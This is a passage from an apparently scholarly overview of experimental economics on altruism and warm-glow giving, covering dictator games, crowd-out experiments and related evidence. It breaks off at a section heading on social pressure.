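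The estimated functions predicted behavior in other experiments fairly well. Weighted by the share of each type, they came close to average giving in several other dictator games. They also implied that 6 to 22% of people would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and about 20% did in an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Miller. For small public goods games, the predictions were similar to first-round giving and to average giving, but people gave less than predicted in the last round.

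Some students also disliked being behind, which a positive λ can't represent. In the last session, students faced fixed divisions of tokens, such as 10 for themselves and 130 for the partner, and chose how many cents each token would be worth, from 0 to 10. Anyone who cares about both payoffs, or only their own, should choose 10. In this example, choosing 6 instead would cost the student 40 cents and the partner $5.20. Eight of the 34 students chose less than 10 at least once, mostly when the partner was ahead. Four of the eight made choices that no convex preference could explain, even allowing for envy.

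### Fifty decisions and larger samples

With only eight decisions per person, Andreoni and Miller had to pool students to estimate their preferences. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, could estimate each person's preferences separately because 76 Berkeley students each made 50 decisions, clicking on the division they wanted along a budget line on a screen. The additional decisions also made the consistency test much harder to pass by chance. All 25,000 simulated random choosers violated GARP, with an average consistency index of 0.60, and only 12 scored above 0.90.

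Only eight students had no violations, and all eight kept everything every time. But 71% had an index above 0.90, and 54% above 0.95. Most people who share therefore contradict themselves if they make enough decisions, but usually only slightly. The working paper also shows that someone choosing at random from eight random budgets has an average index of 0.91, so the high scores in Andreoni and Miller's experiment are weaker evidence of consistency than they look.

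Fewer students fit a type exactly in the study by Fisman and colleagues, where each made more decisions. Of the 76 students, 20 were perfectly selfish, two maximised the total payoff and two equalised payoffs. Among the 45 whose preferences the researchers could estimate, 24 leaned towards raising the total, 16 towards reducing differences, and five spent a constant share on the partner whatever the price of giving. The version published under the same title, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007), added budgets to divide among three people, to separate how much people give up for others from how they choose between two other people.

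Students are an unusual sample, so later studies tested other people. Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv, in *The Distributional Preferences of Americans*, used a national panel and found that choices were generally consistent with maximising a utility function. About as many people focused on equality as on the total payoff, and the measured preferences also predicted participants' political decisions. Fisman, Jakiela and colleagues (2023), in *The distributional preferences of Americans, 2013–2016*, found that people's preferences in 2013 strongly predicted their preferences in 2016, but that people whose household income had risen became more self-interested. This fits poorly with a fixed P + λΠ, because a dollar should matter less to people who have become richer, making it easier for them to give.

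Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, studied 1,731 people in Switzerland and used an algorithm to group them without specifying the types in advance. It found three groups in each of four data sets. Between 45 and 53% of people were averse to inequality in both directions, and would pay to help someone poorer or to take money from someone richer. Another 30 to 42% would pay to help but not to harm, and 10 to 24% were mostly selfish. A model with just these three types predicted 67 to 73% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as well as a model with separate parameters for each person. A machine learning program trained on the same choices predicted 28 to 33%.

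The largest Swiss group has a λ that is positive towards people poorer than themselves and negative towards people richer than themselves. The negative λ matters in a laboratory, where the partner may end up ahead, but much less for charity, since most recipients are poorer than their donors.

*The Policy Preferences of Senior Civil Servants* (Naseer, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same method to people who allocate public money. It asked nearly 1,000 Pakistani officials to divide resources between their two main policy priorities at varying prices. The officials' choices were also generally consistent and varied as widely, although they were not giving away their own money.

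A smooth utility function may still miss some of what people care about. *Basic Needs Satisfaction as a Fundamental Distributive Principle* (Dohmen, Meyer and Walkowitz, 2026) reports on dictator games with 446 people in Germany and Georgia. Many of them gave up income, and accepted a smaller total payoff, to bring another person up to the level of their basic needs. These givers value the dollar that gets someone to that level more than the dollars just before or after it.

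### Altruism or warm glow?

Consistent choices are compatible with either sympathy or warm glow. In a dictator game the recipient has only what the dictator gives, so the recipient's total, *G*, equals the dictator's gift, *g*. Deb, Gazzale and Kotchen (2014) point out in *Testing motives for charitable giving* that Andreoni and Miller called their preferences altruistic because the second payoff belonged to another person, but that the same utility function, applied to a public good, is the usual model of warm glow.

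The varying prices do rule out one kind of warm glow. A person who enjoys only the sacrifice, measured in tokens given up, should pass the same number whether a token brings the partner one point or two. Students who held 60 tokens, worth a point each to themselves, passed 14.6 on average when a token brought the partner one point and 19.4 when it brought two. They cared about how much the partner received, as an altruist would, but so would someone who enjoys being the person who provided it. To separate these two motives, an experimenter has to let somebody else give to the same recipient.

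### Changing what is on offer

Generosity may also depend on options that a person doesn't choose. In John List's 2007 experiment, which Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) review in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, the dictator had $10 and the recipient $5. When dictators could give anything from nothing to $5, about 70% gave something, and many gave $2.50. List gave other dictators the added option of taking $1 from the recipient. Only 20% took the dollar, but the cluster at $2.50 disappeared, and the most common choice was to give nothing.

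With a concave utility function, the share of givers should have stayed near 70%. Someone whose best choice is to give $2.50 finds giving nothing worse and taking $1 worse still, so the option to take should affect only people who were already giving nothing. If preferences are consistent but not concave, some givers might switch to taking, but none should switch to giving nothing, which they could have done before. Capraro and colleagues conclude that some givers did switch to giving nothing, and that preferences over payoffs alone cannot explain this. They add that Nicholas Bardsley obtained a similar result in 2008.

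*Moral Costs and Rational Choice* gives a milder reading of the earlier experiments, as evidence against concave utility but largely compatible with consistent choice. It then reports a more demanding test with over 325 dictators, whose choices violated the contraction axiom. This axiom requires that a person who chooses an option from a menu still choose it when other options are removed.

Other changes have similar effects. Some dictators will pay $1 to avoid a $10 game altogether. They keep $9 and the recipient gets nothing, although by playing they could have kept $10, or kept $9 and given $1. When people choose between an equal division and an unequal one with a larger total, more of them choose the larger total if the instructions call it "more generous", and more choose equality if the instructions call that "more fair". A small change in wording can therefore move people between the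 equalising and total-maximising types. Dictators also gave less in two well-known studies that hid their choices even from the experimenter. Average giving was 9% and 15% in those studies, which Andreoni and Miller left out of their comparison for that reason, against 23% in their own experiment.

Andreoni and Miller had an answer to such findings before most of them appeared. They proposed that utility depends on the two payoffs and on features of the situation, such as its rules, wording and anonymity. Preferences should be well behaved while these features stay fixed and shift systematically when they change. Without the second condition, one could explain any reversal by saying that the situation had changed, and the proposal would be open to Olson's complaint about theories that no evidence could count against.

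One way to make the shift systematic is to measure a gift against the least generous act available. Leaving the recipient's $5 alone is then the meanest choice in List's first game but a small kindness in the second, where taking is possible, so a dictator can feel decent and keep the $10. In *Poking Holes and Adding Points in Dictator Games*, Cox, Deck and colleagues (2025) removed options from dictators' menus and added others to test two theories with reference points against conventional theory. None of the three theories fully accounted for what people did, partly because behaviour in some treatments differed from that in earlier experiments run in slightly different ways.

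Because of this objection, a laboratory figure such as 23% should not be used as a measure of how generous people are. The objection is weaker against the evidence on prices, which comes from comparing choices that the same person made in the same setting.

### Choosing not to know

Another experiment raises doubts about whether givers care about the recipient's payoff at all. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) let dictators choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for the recipient, and $5 for each. About three-quarters chose the equal division. Other dictators knew which option paid them $6 and which paid them $5, but not which paid the recipient $5 and which paid $1. The recipient's payoffs had been assigned at random, and dictators could click a button to see them for free. Nearly half did not click, and when the $6 option left the recipient with $1, most dictators took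 it.

Sympathy cannot explain this. In the first version, a dictator who maximises *s* + λ*o* chooses the equal division if 5 + 5λ is more than 6 + λ, so λ must be above a quarter. In the second version, a dictator who doesn't look takes the $6, and the recipient gets $3 on average, which is worth 6 + 3λ. One who looks will find half the time that the $6 option also pays the recipient $5, and can otherwise choose $5 each, for an average of 5.5 + 5λ. Looking is also better whenever λ is above a quarter, so the three-quarters who would share when they know the payoffs should all have looked.

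Part of the effect is inertia. Zachary Grossman (2014) repeated the experiment with different buttons, and found that 45% of dictators remained ignorant when they had to click to learn the payoffs, 25% when they had to click either way, and only 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant. The 25% is about the share who take the $6 when the payoffs are shown, so when people must actively choose, those who decline to look may simply be selfish. But a person with a λ of 0.5 loses the equivalent of 50 cents by not looking, which is a lot to give up to avoid one click. Many people who share when they can see the consequences seem content not to see them.

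Such people would behave selfishly towards a charity until someone told them about its work, and would then give. This may be one reason Andreoni and Payne found that donations fell when charities cut their fundraising.

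## Experiments that separate warm glow from altruism

Experimenters separate altruism from warm glow in a dictator game by giving the recipient part of the money in advance and taking the same amount from the dictator.

Suppose a dictator with $20 gives $8 to a recipient who has nothing. The experimenter then starts the dictator with $17 and the recipient with $3. The dictator can still finish with $12 and leave the recipient with $8 by giving only $5. A dictator who cares only about what each of them ends up with will therefore cut the gift by $3, which is complete crowd-out. A dictator who cares only about the gift, and always gives away 40% of what they have, will cut it by $1.20, to $6.80. This 40% crowd-out happens only because the dictator is poorer. The test works because moving the $3 changes the gift needed to reach each outcome without changing which outcomes are possible. It fails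 for a dictator who would have given less than $3, because they cannot cut their gift by that much.

### Forced contributions

The linear public goods game does not suit this test because a selfish player contributes nothing, so a tax has no voluntary gift to displace. Andreoni's 1993 experiment instead used a payoff table for groups of three in which each player's best contribution depends on what the other two contribute. Each player had seven tokens. If all three contribute three tokens, each earns 61 cents, and none can earn more by changing alone. If all three contribute six, each earns $1.09, but a player who contributed nothing while the other two gave six would earn $2.10.

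Thirty-six students played this game for 20 rounds, changing partners after every four. Another 36 had to contribute at least two tokens each, which represented a tax spent on the public good. Selfish players should still contribute three tokens, two compulsory and one voluntary. Complete crowd-out would therefore have left total contributions the same in both conditions.

| | Tokens contributed, no tax | Tokens contributed, tax included | Crowd-out | Crowd-out allowing for the floor |
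|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 2.78 | 3.35 | 71.5% | 84% |
| Last round with each set of partners | 2.63 | 2.95 | 84% | 98% |

The taxed players contributed 0.57 tokens more, so they cancelled about 71% of the tax. Part of the gap exists because a taxed player can't contribute less than two tokens. Untaxed players chose zero or one in 16% of cases, and the tax pushes such players up to two whatever their motives. The right-hand column shows what crowd-out would be if these players had paid the tax and added nothing. On that assumption, almost no sign of warm glow remains in the last round with each set of partners, when players can no longer gain by encouraging one another. But the floor doesn't explain the whole gap, because taxed players contributed four or more tokens in 39% of cases and untaxed players in 26%.

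Andreoni also checked whether the taxed players' smaller payoff table caused the result. Eighteen students used the full table with a minimum of two tokens, and another 18 used the tax table with extra rows and columns. The first group contributed an average of 3.35 tokens and the second 3.50, similar to the taxed players' contributions.

Andreoni was cautious about calling this warm glow, since a tax also guarantees each player that the others will contribute something, which may make people who hate being exploited readier to cooperate. Bolton and Katok (1998), in *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, went further and argued that ordinary altruism could produce almost any amount of crowd-out in this game. Suppose each player cares about whichever is lower, their own earnings or the average earnings of the other two. If all three contribute four tokens, each earns 86 cents.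 A player who drops to three earns 93 cents but cuts the others to 72, and one who goes up to five earns only 76. Such players will therefore stay at four, and for the same reason they would stay at three or five if all of them were contributing that amount. A group might settle at three tokens without the tax and at five with it, or the other way round, even though nobody in it enjoys giving for its own sake.

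Repeating the experiment has not settled how large crowd-out is. Matthias Sutter and Hannelore Weck-Hannemann found almost complete crowd-out when they repeated Andreoni's conditions in 2004. Vesterlund and her co-authors report that Kenneth Chan and others found crowd-out of either 96% or 67% in 2002, depending on the size of the tax, and that an experiment in 2012 produced 90%.

### Money already in the recipient's hands

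Bolton and Katok avoided the problem of multiple equilibria by returning to the dictator game, in which players don't have to guess what anyone else will choose. Students at Penn State divided $20 with an anonymous partner. In one version, the dictator started with $18 and the recipient with $2. In the other, they started with $15 and $5. The most common positive gifts were $8 in the first version and $5 in the second, each of which leaves both people with $10. Dictators who want an equal division thus behave as pure altruists should.

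*Impure Altruism in Dictators' Giving* (Korenok, Millner and Razzolini, 2011) reports that the average gift in Bolton and Katok's experiment fell by 86 cents from the first version to the second, or 29% of the $3 transfer. This raw figure understates crowd-out, because many dictators gave nothing in the first version and had nothing to cut. Bolton and Katok allowed for this by subtracting $3 from every gift in the first version, stopping at zero, and comparing the results with the gifts in the second. They estimated crowd-out at 73.7%.

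Bolton and Katok's evidence that crowd-out was incomplete is thin. With 42 dictators in the first version and 46 in the second, they could not rule out complete crowd-out. They could after adding 27 dictators from another version, but only narrowly (p = 0.045). In the added version, the coin toss that decided which students' choices as dictator would count came before the choices, while in the other two it came after. In a related test, Konow's *Mixed Feelings* compared dictators whose recipients had nothing with dictators whose recipients already had $4. Crowd-out was again incomplete, but the results ruled out warm glow as the only motive.

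The wording of the instructions strongly affected giving. In an earlier experiment with the same amounts, Bolton and Katok described the task as a game between Player A and Player B, and students gave far less than when they read about a "distribution task". Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005), in *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, tested the effect of the description directly. Each subject chose a charity from a list, and the starting amounts for the subject and the charity were again $18 and $2, or $15 and $5. Some subjects were told only these amounts. Others were told that they had begun with $20 and that a tax had taken part of it for their charity. The possible outcomes were identical, yet crowd-out was complete when the instructions mentioned the tax and zero when they didn't.

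A pure altruist would cut the gift by $3 under either description. Eckel and colleagues concluded that their subjects were pure warm-glow givers who counted the tax as part of their own giving, provided they knew they had paid it. This differs from Andreoni's model, in which a tax brings no warm glow. It also undermines the crowd-out test, because people with no altruism could then show complete crowd-out. Experimenters who rely on the test have to assume that subjects don't count money taken from them as their own giving.

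### Changing the price of a gift

Palfrey and Prisbrey's 1997 experiment varied the cost of contributing rather than other people's gifts. Each member of a group of four privately learned how much a token was worth to keep, which was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 20. A contributed token brought every member the same publicly known amount. If that amount was 3 and a player's own token was worth 8, contributing it cost the player 5 and brought the other three people 3 each.

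Someone motivated only by warm glow should contribute whenever the cost is below some limit, while a sympathetic player's limit should rise with the others' gain. Palfrey and Prisbrey found no significant rise. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) found that people contributed more when the others gained more, so the two studies point to different motives.

Crumpler and Grossman (2008), in *An experimental test of warm glow giving*, suggest a reason the two studies disagree. A player's cost of contributing could vary by 19 units in the 1997 experiment, but it was either one cent or three in the 2002 experiment. The gain to each of the other players varied over a similar range in both, from 3 to 15 units in 1997 and from 2 to 12 cents in 2002. Experimenters who barely vary the cost of getting the warm glow are unlikely to see people respond to it. If this is right, the two studies differ mainly in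 which motive they gave subjects more opportunity to show.

### A gift that changes nothing

Crumpler and Grossman also tried to remove the altruistic reason for giving. Each subject chose one of ten charities and then received $10 to divide between themselves and the charity. The experimenter added whatever was needed to bring the subject's gift up to $10, and the instructions stated that the charity would receive "neither more nor less than $10".

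Because the gift does no good here, only the glow remains, and a pure altruist should keep the whole $10.

Of the 102 subjects who showed afterwards that they had understood the rules, 57% gave something, and the average gift was about 20% of the money. In the first two sessions 77% of these subjects gave, but in the later sessions, where the decision sheet included a short quiz on the rules, only 51% did. Crumpler and Grossman compared the 20% with the 30 to 50% that subjects gave in experiments where a gift did add to the charity's income, and concluded that warm glow motivates a substantial part of all giving, at least in the laboratory.

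In this design, however, each dollar a subject gives saves the experimenter a dollar. Crumpler and Grossman acknowledged that some subjects might give out of kindness to the experimenter. Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2011), in *An Experimental Investigation of Intrinsic Motivations for Giving*, measured that kindness directly at the University of Southampton. Each subject made three decisions about £10, in random order, and received the outcome of one. One decision let them share the money with the experimenters, another let them give to a charity that would receive £10 in total regardless of their gift, and the third let them give to a charity that received whatever they gave.

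Subjects gave about as much to the experimenters as they did to the charity when its total was fixed, so Crumpler and Grossman's method gives an upper limit on warm glow. This was 28% of the £10 among subjects who faced the fixed-total decision first. For a lower limit, Tonin and Vlassopoulos looked at subjects who gave the experimenters nothing, and found that they still gave the charity 22%. When gifts did add to the charity's income, subjects gave another 20 to 26% of the £10, so warm glow and altruism were roughly equal in size. But the rules were hard to follow, and 98 of the 238 subjects made a mistake in the quiz about the fixed total, although 68 of these did understand that the charity would receive £10 in any case.

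Tonin and Vlassopoulos attributed that other half to pure altruism, which is a little odd given the charities involved. The most popular was Cancer Research UK, whose budget a £5 gift cannot noticeably change. Someone who values only the total a charity receives, as in the logarithmic model, should give no more to such a charity when the gift adds to that total than when it doesn't. The subjects gave nearly twice as much when it did, so they must have valued what their own £5 would do, regardless of the charity's other funds. Crumpler and Grossman's design removes this motive too, because a gift that the experimenter fully offsets has no effect. The method can therefore show that people get some warm glow from gifts that have no effect, but the rest of what they give may not be altruism in the sense of the neutrality theorems.

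The Southampton experiment also tested for warm glow without using crowd-out. Only one decision in three counted, so an altruist should treat each as if it were the only one. But people may get warm glow from choosing generously whether or not the choice takes effect, and may want less of it once they have had some. Subjects did give more in their earlier decisions, though people may also give less as a task becomes familiar. If warm glow does wear off, experiments with many decisions and one payment will tend to understate it.

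### One crowd-out figure, many motives

Even a perfectly measured crowd-out rate isn't enough to tell how much of each motive a person has. Suppose a donor has $40, their charity has already received $10 from others, and a small tax-funded grant reduces their gift by 80% of the grant's value. In the logarithmic model, where *a* is the weight on the charity's total and *b* the weight on the glow, Vesterlund and her co-authors point out that this fits a donor with an *a* of 0.40 and a *b* of 0.10. It also fits 0.27 and 0.01, or 0.35 and 0.35. It even fits an *a* of zero and a *b* of 0.80, meaning someone who doesn't care about the charity's total and gives away four fifths of whatever they have.

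These people behave differently when the charity is richer. The table shows the model's predictions when the government takes $6 from a donor with $46 and gives it to a charity that has received either $4 or $28 from others.

| *a* (charity's total) | *b* (warm glow) | Crowd-out, others give $4 | Crowd-out, others give $28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.27 | 0.01 | 90% | 8% |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 84% | 57% |
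| 0.35 | 0.35 | 82% | 73% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 80% | 80% |

At the lower level, the four donors with some warm glow have similar crowd-out, but at the higher level it ranges from 8 to 80%. As the level rises, crowd-out stays the same for a pure altruist and for a pure warm-glow giver, and falls for anyone with both motives. Measuring crowd-out at two levels can therefore identify the weights on both motives and test whether crowd-out falls as the theory predicts.

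Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Huan Xie published an experiment on this plan in 2017. The main difficulty was controlling what others give. Subjects can't know what everyone else has given to the Red Cross, and no laboratory gift will change its total much. So the experimenters created a separate charity for each of 85 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, pairing each student with a different child aged 1 to 12 whose family had suffered a severe house fire. The American Red Cross already gave these families shelter, clothing and a meal, but had nothing for the children. The student could give money for books, which the Red Cross would hand to the child. A research foundation would also give a fixed sum, and the students knew that nobody else would provide any books.

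Each student decided how much to give under each of six budgets, which they saw in one of six random orders. The budgets differed in how much the foundation gave and how much the student had to divide. Each row of the table compares two budgets.

| What the comparison measures | Foundation's gift | Student's money |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd-out when others give little | rises from $4 to $10 | falls from $46 to $40 |
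| Crowd-out when others give a lot | rises from $28 to $34 | falls from $46 to $40 |
| Reaction to a bigger gift from the foundation, low level | rises from $4 to $10 | stays at $40 |
| Reaction to a bigger gift from the foundation, high level | rises from $28 to $34 | stays at $40 |
| Share of extra money passed on, low level | stays at $4 | rises from $40 to $46 |
| Share of extra money passed on, high level | stays at $28 | rises from $40 to $46 |

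Between the first two rows, $6 moves from the student to the child's fund, as it would with a tax-funded grant. One budget was picked at random and carried out, and even the experimenters didn't know which student had made which choices.

The students gave $20.82 on average, about half of what they had. One never gave anything and five always gave everything. When the foundation gave little, crowd-out was 97%, which is statistically indistinguishable from complete. When it gave a lot, crowd-out was 82%, significantly below 100% (p = 0.034). Both figures allow for students who gave nothing or everything and so couldn't adjust freely. Simple averages gave 94% and 77%. An experimenter who had measured only one level would have concluded that people are pure altruists if it was the lower level, and that they are not if it was the higher.

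The fall in crowd-out is the central result, and the evidence for it is moderate. The estimated drop was 18 percentage points when the experimenters analysed both levels together (p = 0.07). The students' reactions to a more generous foundation are firmer evidence. When the foundation gave an extra dollar at no cost to them, they cut their gifts by 64 cents at the low level and by 42 cents at the high level (p = 0.013 for the difference). They gave away 32 to 36 cents of each extra dollar of their own, with little difference between the levels. A pure altruist who does that will cut the gift by 64 to 68 cents when somebody else gives a dollar. The students' cut was in that range at the low level but well below it at the high level.

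The best-fitting weights for the group as a whole were 0.594 for the child's total and 0.021 for the glow. The glow weight was significantly different from zero but made up only about 3% of the sum of the two weights. With these weights, the model predicts a crowd-out of 98% at the low level and 90% at the high level. This change is in the right direction but less than half the measured size, though the difference is within the margin of error of the measured figures.

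These weights also predict much less giving than Crumpler and Grossman observed. A person with an *a* of 0.594 and a *b* of 0.021 who has $10, and whose gift the experimenter fully offsets, should give about 52 cents. Crumpler and Grossman's subjects gave about four times that share of their money. Kindness to the experimenter may explain part of the difference, and subjects choosing a favourite charity may enjoy giving to it more than students paired with an unknown child. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie expected their estimates to hold better for other humanitarian causes than for gifts to a donor's old university. The recipient in their experiment, a small child who has just lost a home and needs books, is close to the best case for altruism.

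The result also depends on assumptions about tastes. Vesterlund and her co-authors prove that crowd-out must fall steadily if utility is a sum of separate terms for consumption, the charity's total and the glow, and if each term flattens out at a diminishing rate. Logarithms meet these conditions. Without such restrictions, the theory predicts only what Andreoni designed it to predict. Chan, Knowles and colleagues (2025) also caution, in *Measuring strength of altruistic motives*, that students might have read the foundation's donation as a hint about how much to give. If a larger donation suggested that they should give more, crowd-out would have fallen even without warm glow.

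### Individual weights

The averages hide differences between people like those Andreoni and Miller found. Each student made six decisions, so Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie could estimate separate weights for 78 of the 85.

| Motive | Students | Share of all 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism only | 37 | 43.5% |
| Both | 33 | 38.8% |
| Warm glow only | 8 | 9.4% |
| No estimate possible | 7 | 8.2% |

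Most students with both motives put more weight on altruism, and only five put more on warm glow. For the median student, warm glow made up 2.6% of the combined weight on the two motives. The mean was 21%, because a small group put nearly all their weight on warm glow. The estimates for individual students are rough, since each rests on six choices, and a single pair of weights for the whole group predicted average gifts better than the separate estimates did.

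Korenok and colleagues reached a similar division without assuming any formula for utility. They gave 119 dictators 18 budgets each, varying what a gift cost and what the dictator and the recipient started with. The choices of 40% of the dictators fitted some utility function of the two final payoffs, and the choices of 66% fitted some function that also included the gift. The choices of the extra 26% make sense only if they care how the recipient got the money, though part of the gain must come from a more permissive test, since the larger model contains the smaller one.

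In a quicker method, introduced in 2018 by Lata Gangadharan, Philip Grossman and two colleagues, participants do Crumpler and Grossman's task and then make an ordinary donation. In the version that Chan and colleagues used, a participant receives 100 points and decides how much to give to a charity that will receive 100 points in total whatever the participant gives. The participant then learns, unexpectedly, that they can give more from what is left, and that this gift will add to the charity's total. People who give only in the first step count as warm-glow givers, people who give only in the second as pure altruists, and people who give in both as impure altruists.

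The classification assumes that people use up their warm glow in the first step. If they didn't, a warm-glow giver would give again in the second step and look like an impure altruist. Gangadharan and her co-authors checked this with 18 extra participants who did the first task twice. They gave the first time, but nobody gave the second time.

In 2023 Gangadharan, Grossman and Xue held warm glow constant and used willingness to pay to measure the strength of altruism. Their task began with a yes-or-no decision about a donation that had only a 10% chance of reaching the charity. About 40% of participants gave nothing. Chan and colleagues think this method misses many people who are somewhat generous, since only about 6% gave nothing in their own experiment.

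That experiment tried to calculate a weight for each person from the two-step task. Chan and colleagues assumed logarithmic preferences, so each gift gives an equation for the two weights, *a* and *b*. Someone who gives 20 points and then 30 more, for example, must have an *a* of about 0.68 and a *b* of about 0.06. The researchers then rescaled the weights so that each starts at zero and calculated altruism's share of the total, which is 73% for this person.

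Of 357 people recruited online in April 2023, 36% were classified as warm-glow givers, 9% as pure altruists and 48% as impure altruists, while 6% gave nothing. The share of warm-glow givers is much higher than in Pittsburgh, but much of the gap could come from the task. In the logarithmic model, a person gives in the second step only if *a* is above one half, because the charity already has 100 points and the person has no more than that. Someone with an *a* of 0.4 and a little warm glow would give only in the first step and so count as a pure warm-glow giver, despite caring a good deal about the charity. The rescaling sets that person's altruism to zero. The stakes were also small, since 100 points were worth £1.

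The method could not measure a weight for 52% of the participants. Most of them gave away all their points, which shows only that they would have given at least that much. Women were more likely than men to give everything (59% versus 38%), so the participants with a measured weight are not representative of the rest.

Chan and colleagues compared their measure with a survey question from Jeffrey Carpenter, which asked whether the total given by everyone, the person's own gift, or something else mattered most the last time they gave. People who chose the total had a higher altruism share than everyone else (p = 0.003). But their share was not significantly different from that of people who chose their own gift (p = 0.15), which is the most important comparison for validating the measure. *The Shape of Warm Glow* (Carpenter 2018) used a real fundraiser to estimate preferences. Among participants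 who said that warm glow was their main motive, the glow rose with the size of the gift, but by less for each extra dollar. This supports the assumption that people can get enough warm glow, but not that a single gift is enough.

### From the laboratory to large charities

Laboratory estimates of crowd-out mostly lie between 70 and 100%, while studies of charities' accounts often find little or none. Ribar and Wilhelm attribute the gap to the number of donors, because altruism becomes a weaker motive for giving an extra dollar as more people give, while warm glow does not weaken.

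Take a student with $40 and the Pittsburgh weights, 0.594 on altruism (*a*) and 0.021 on warm glow (*b*). When others give $4 towards a child's books, the student gives about $23, and altruism accounts for 96% of the reason for giving the last dollar. When others give about $107, the student gives $3.93, and the two motives count equally. When others give $1,000, the student gives $2.19, and warm glow accounts for 94% of the reason for the last dollar. The student's preferences are the same throughout. These figures extend the model far beyond the $34 at which the experiment stopped, so they illustrate the mechanism and don't predict what the students would have done.

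Other differences between the laboratory and the world also suggest that crowd-out is smaller outside the laboratory. Andreoni noted that his payoff table left out sympathy, peer pressure and moral satisfaction from particular causes, any of which might keep people giving after a grant. Hidden taxes would also reduce crowd-out. A taxpayer seldom knows which charity a particular tax dollar went to, and Eckel and colleagues' subjects did not cut their gifts at all when they weren't told about the tax. Crumpler and Grossman add that the number of donors can't explain the field studies in which a grant raised private giving.

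## What the warm glow consists of, and other explanations

The simplest warm-glow model fits someone who gives $500 a year out of $50,000 if *b*, the weight on the glow, is 0.01, and someone who gives $5,000 if *b* is 0.1. An economist who picks *b* after seeing the gift can fit any gift without explaining it. This is the main objection to the model, and Andreoni has conceded part of it. In a 2006 survey, which Name-Correa and Yildirim (2016) quote in *"Giving" in to Social Pressure*, he called warm glow an "ad hoc fix" that needed supporting evidence. Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017), in *Avoiding the Ask*, describe it as a placeholder for more specific motives.

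### Can the model fail?

Edgeworth's λ is open to the same objection, since some value of it will fit almost any single gift. Amartya Sen made the general point in *Rational Fools* (1977). If economists define a person's utility as whatever that person's choices maximise, then in what Sen called an "enchanted world of definitions", anyone who chooses consistently, whether egoist or saint, maximises their own utility.

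The usual reply is that *b* has to stay the same when circumstances change. Someone with a *b* of 0.01 and no concern for the charity's total should keep giving $500 however much other people give, and should give $625 if the government refunds 20%. The Pittsburgh experiment with the children's books could also have contradicted the prediction that crowd-out shrinks as a charity gets richer, but it gave the prediction moderate support.

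This reply is only partly successful, because the predictions come from particular formulas. Without logarithms or some similar restriction, U(*c*, *G*, *g*) allows almost any reaction to a grant. It does require people to make the same choice whenever the available combinations of *c*, *G* and *g* are the same. Experimenters have changed the wording of a choice, the manner of a request and the audience without changing those combinations, and giving has changed considerably. The model is therefore testable, and these results contradict it if it is taken literally. Economists usually respond by letting the strength of the glow vary with the situation. That explains the results only if they can say beforehand which situations will strengthen the glow, and for this they need to know what it consists of.

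### Pleasure

In *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations*, Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart (2007) looked for the pleasure of giving in brain activity. They gave 19 women $100 each and scanned their brains while showing them a series of transfers between their own account and a local food bank's. The women could accept or reject half of the transfers. The other half were compulsory, like a tax, and the women only pressed a button to acknowledge them. At the end, the researchers carried out one transfer of each kind.

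Compulsory transfers to the food bank raised activity in the ventral striatum, an area deep in the brain that also responds to money and food. Ten of the women responded more strongly to the food bank's gains than to their own, and they gave in 58% of the voluntary cases, compared with 31% for the other nine. Both results suggest altruism, because the women had no choice about the compulsory transfers. But when they could choose whether to give, activity in the reward areas was higher, and they rated their satisfaction about 10% higher.

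Part of this difference arose because the women could refuse bad deals, and they rejected 55% of the voluntary transfers that would have cost them money. After allowing for the money they saved, Harbaugh and colleagues still found more activity in two of the reward areas, which they attributed to warm glow. But earlier studies had found that these areas respond more strongly to any reward that people bring about by their own actions, so the extra activity may reflect the pleasure of having a say, which a woman could also get from saying no. The experiment makes it likely that choosing feels good, but with 19 participants it can't show how much ordinary giving depends on that feeling.

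### Guilt

People may also give to avoid feeling bad. *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle* (Andreoni, 1994) compares the glow with the "cold prickle", Andreoni's name for the discomfort of doing harm. Eighty students played ten rounds of the linear public goods game in groups of five that changed every round. Each had 60 tokens, and *m* was 0.5. Half read the usual instructions, which said that each token they contributed would bring every member half a cent. The other half read that each token they kept would take half a cent from every other member, and that everyone would automatically receive 120 cents per round.

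The two games have the same payoffs. Suppose the other four players keep 100 of their 240 tokens. Under the first instructions, they have contributed 140 tokens, which brings you 70 cents. Under the second, you receive 120 cents and lose 50, which also leaves you with 70.

| | Contributing helps others | Keeping harms others |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens contributed, round 1 | 47.5% | 27.8% |
| Tokens contributed, round 10 | 20.9% | 1.0% |
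| Tokens contributed, all rounds | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Students contributing nothing, average round | 34.5% | 63.5% |

Since the payoffs are identical, neither a change in λ nor a glow that depends only on the number of tokens contributed can produce this difference. Andreoni concluded that people enjoy doing good more than they dislike doing harm. Misunderstanding is an unlikely cause, because only one student failed a quiz on the payoffs afterwards.

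If the conclusion is right, guilt at harming others is a weaker motive than pleasure in helping them, but it is doubtful how widely this holds. An earlier one-round experiment found a similar gap, with 85% cooperating when the choice was about a public good and 65% when it was about a public "bad". But of six other psychological studies that Andreoni reviewed, four found no significant effect and one found slightly more cooperation under the negative description, although most of them used loaded words or differed from his game in other ways. Capraro and colleagues report similarly mixed results in dictator games, where dictators who can take the recipient's money behave more generously in some experiments and no differently in others. In a follow-up to Andreoni's study, *A Further Experimental Study of Framing Effects on Free-Riding*, the negative wording mostly affected people with an individualistic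 outlook and had little effect on cooperative people, which may explain why results vary.

### Pressure at the door

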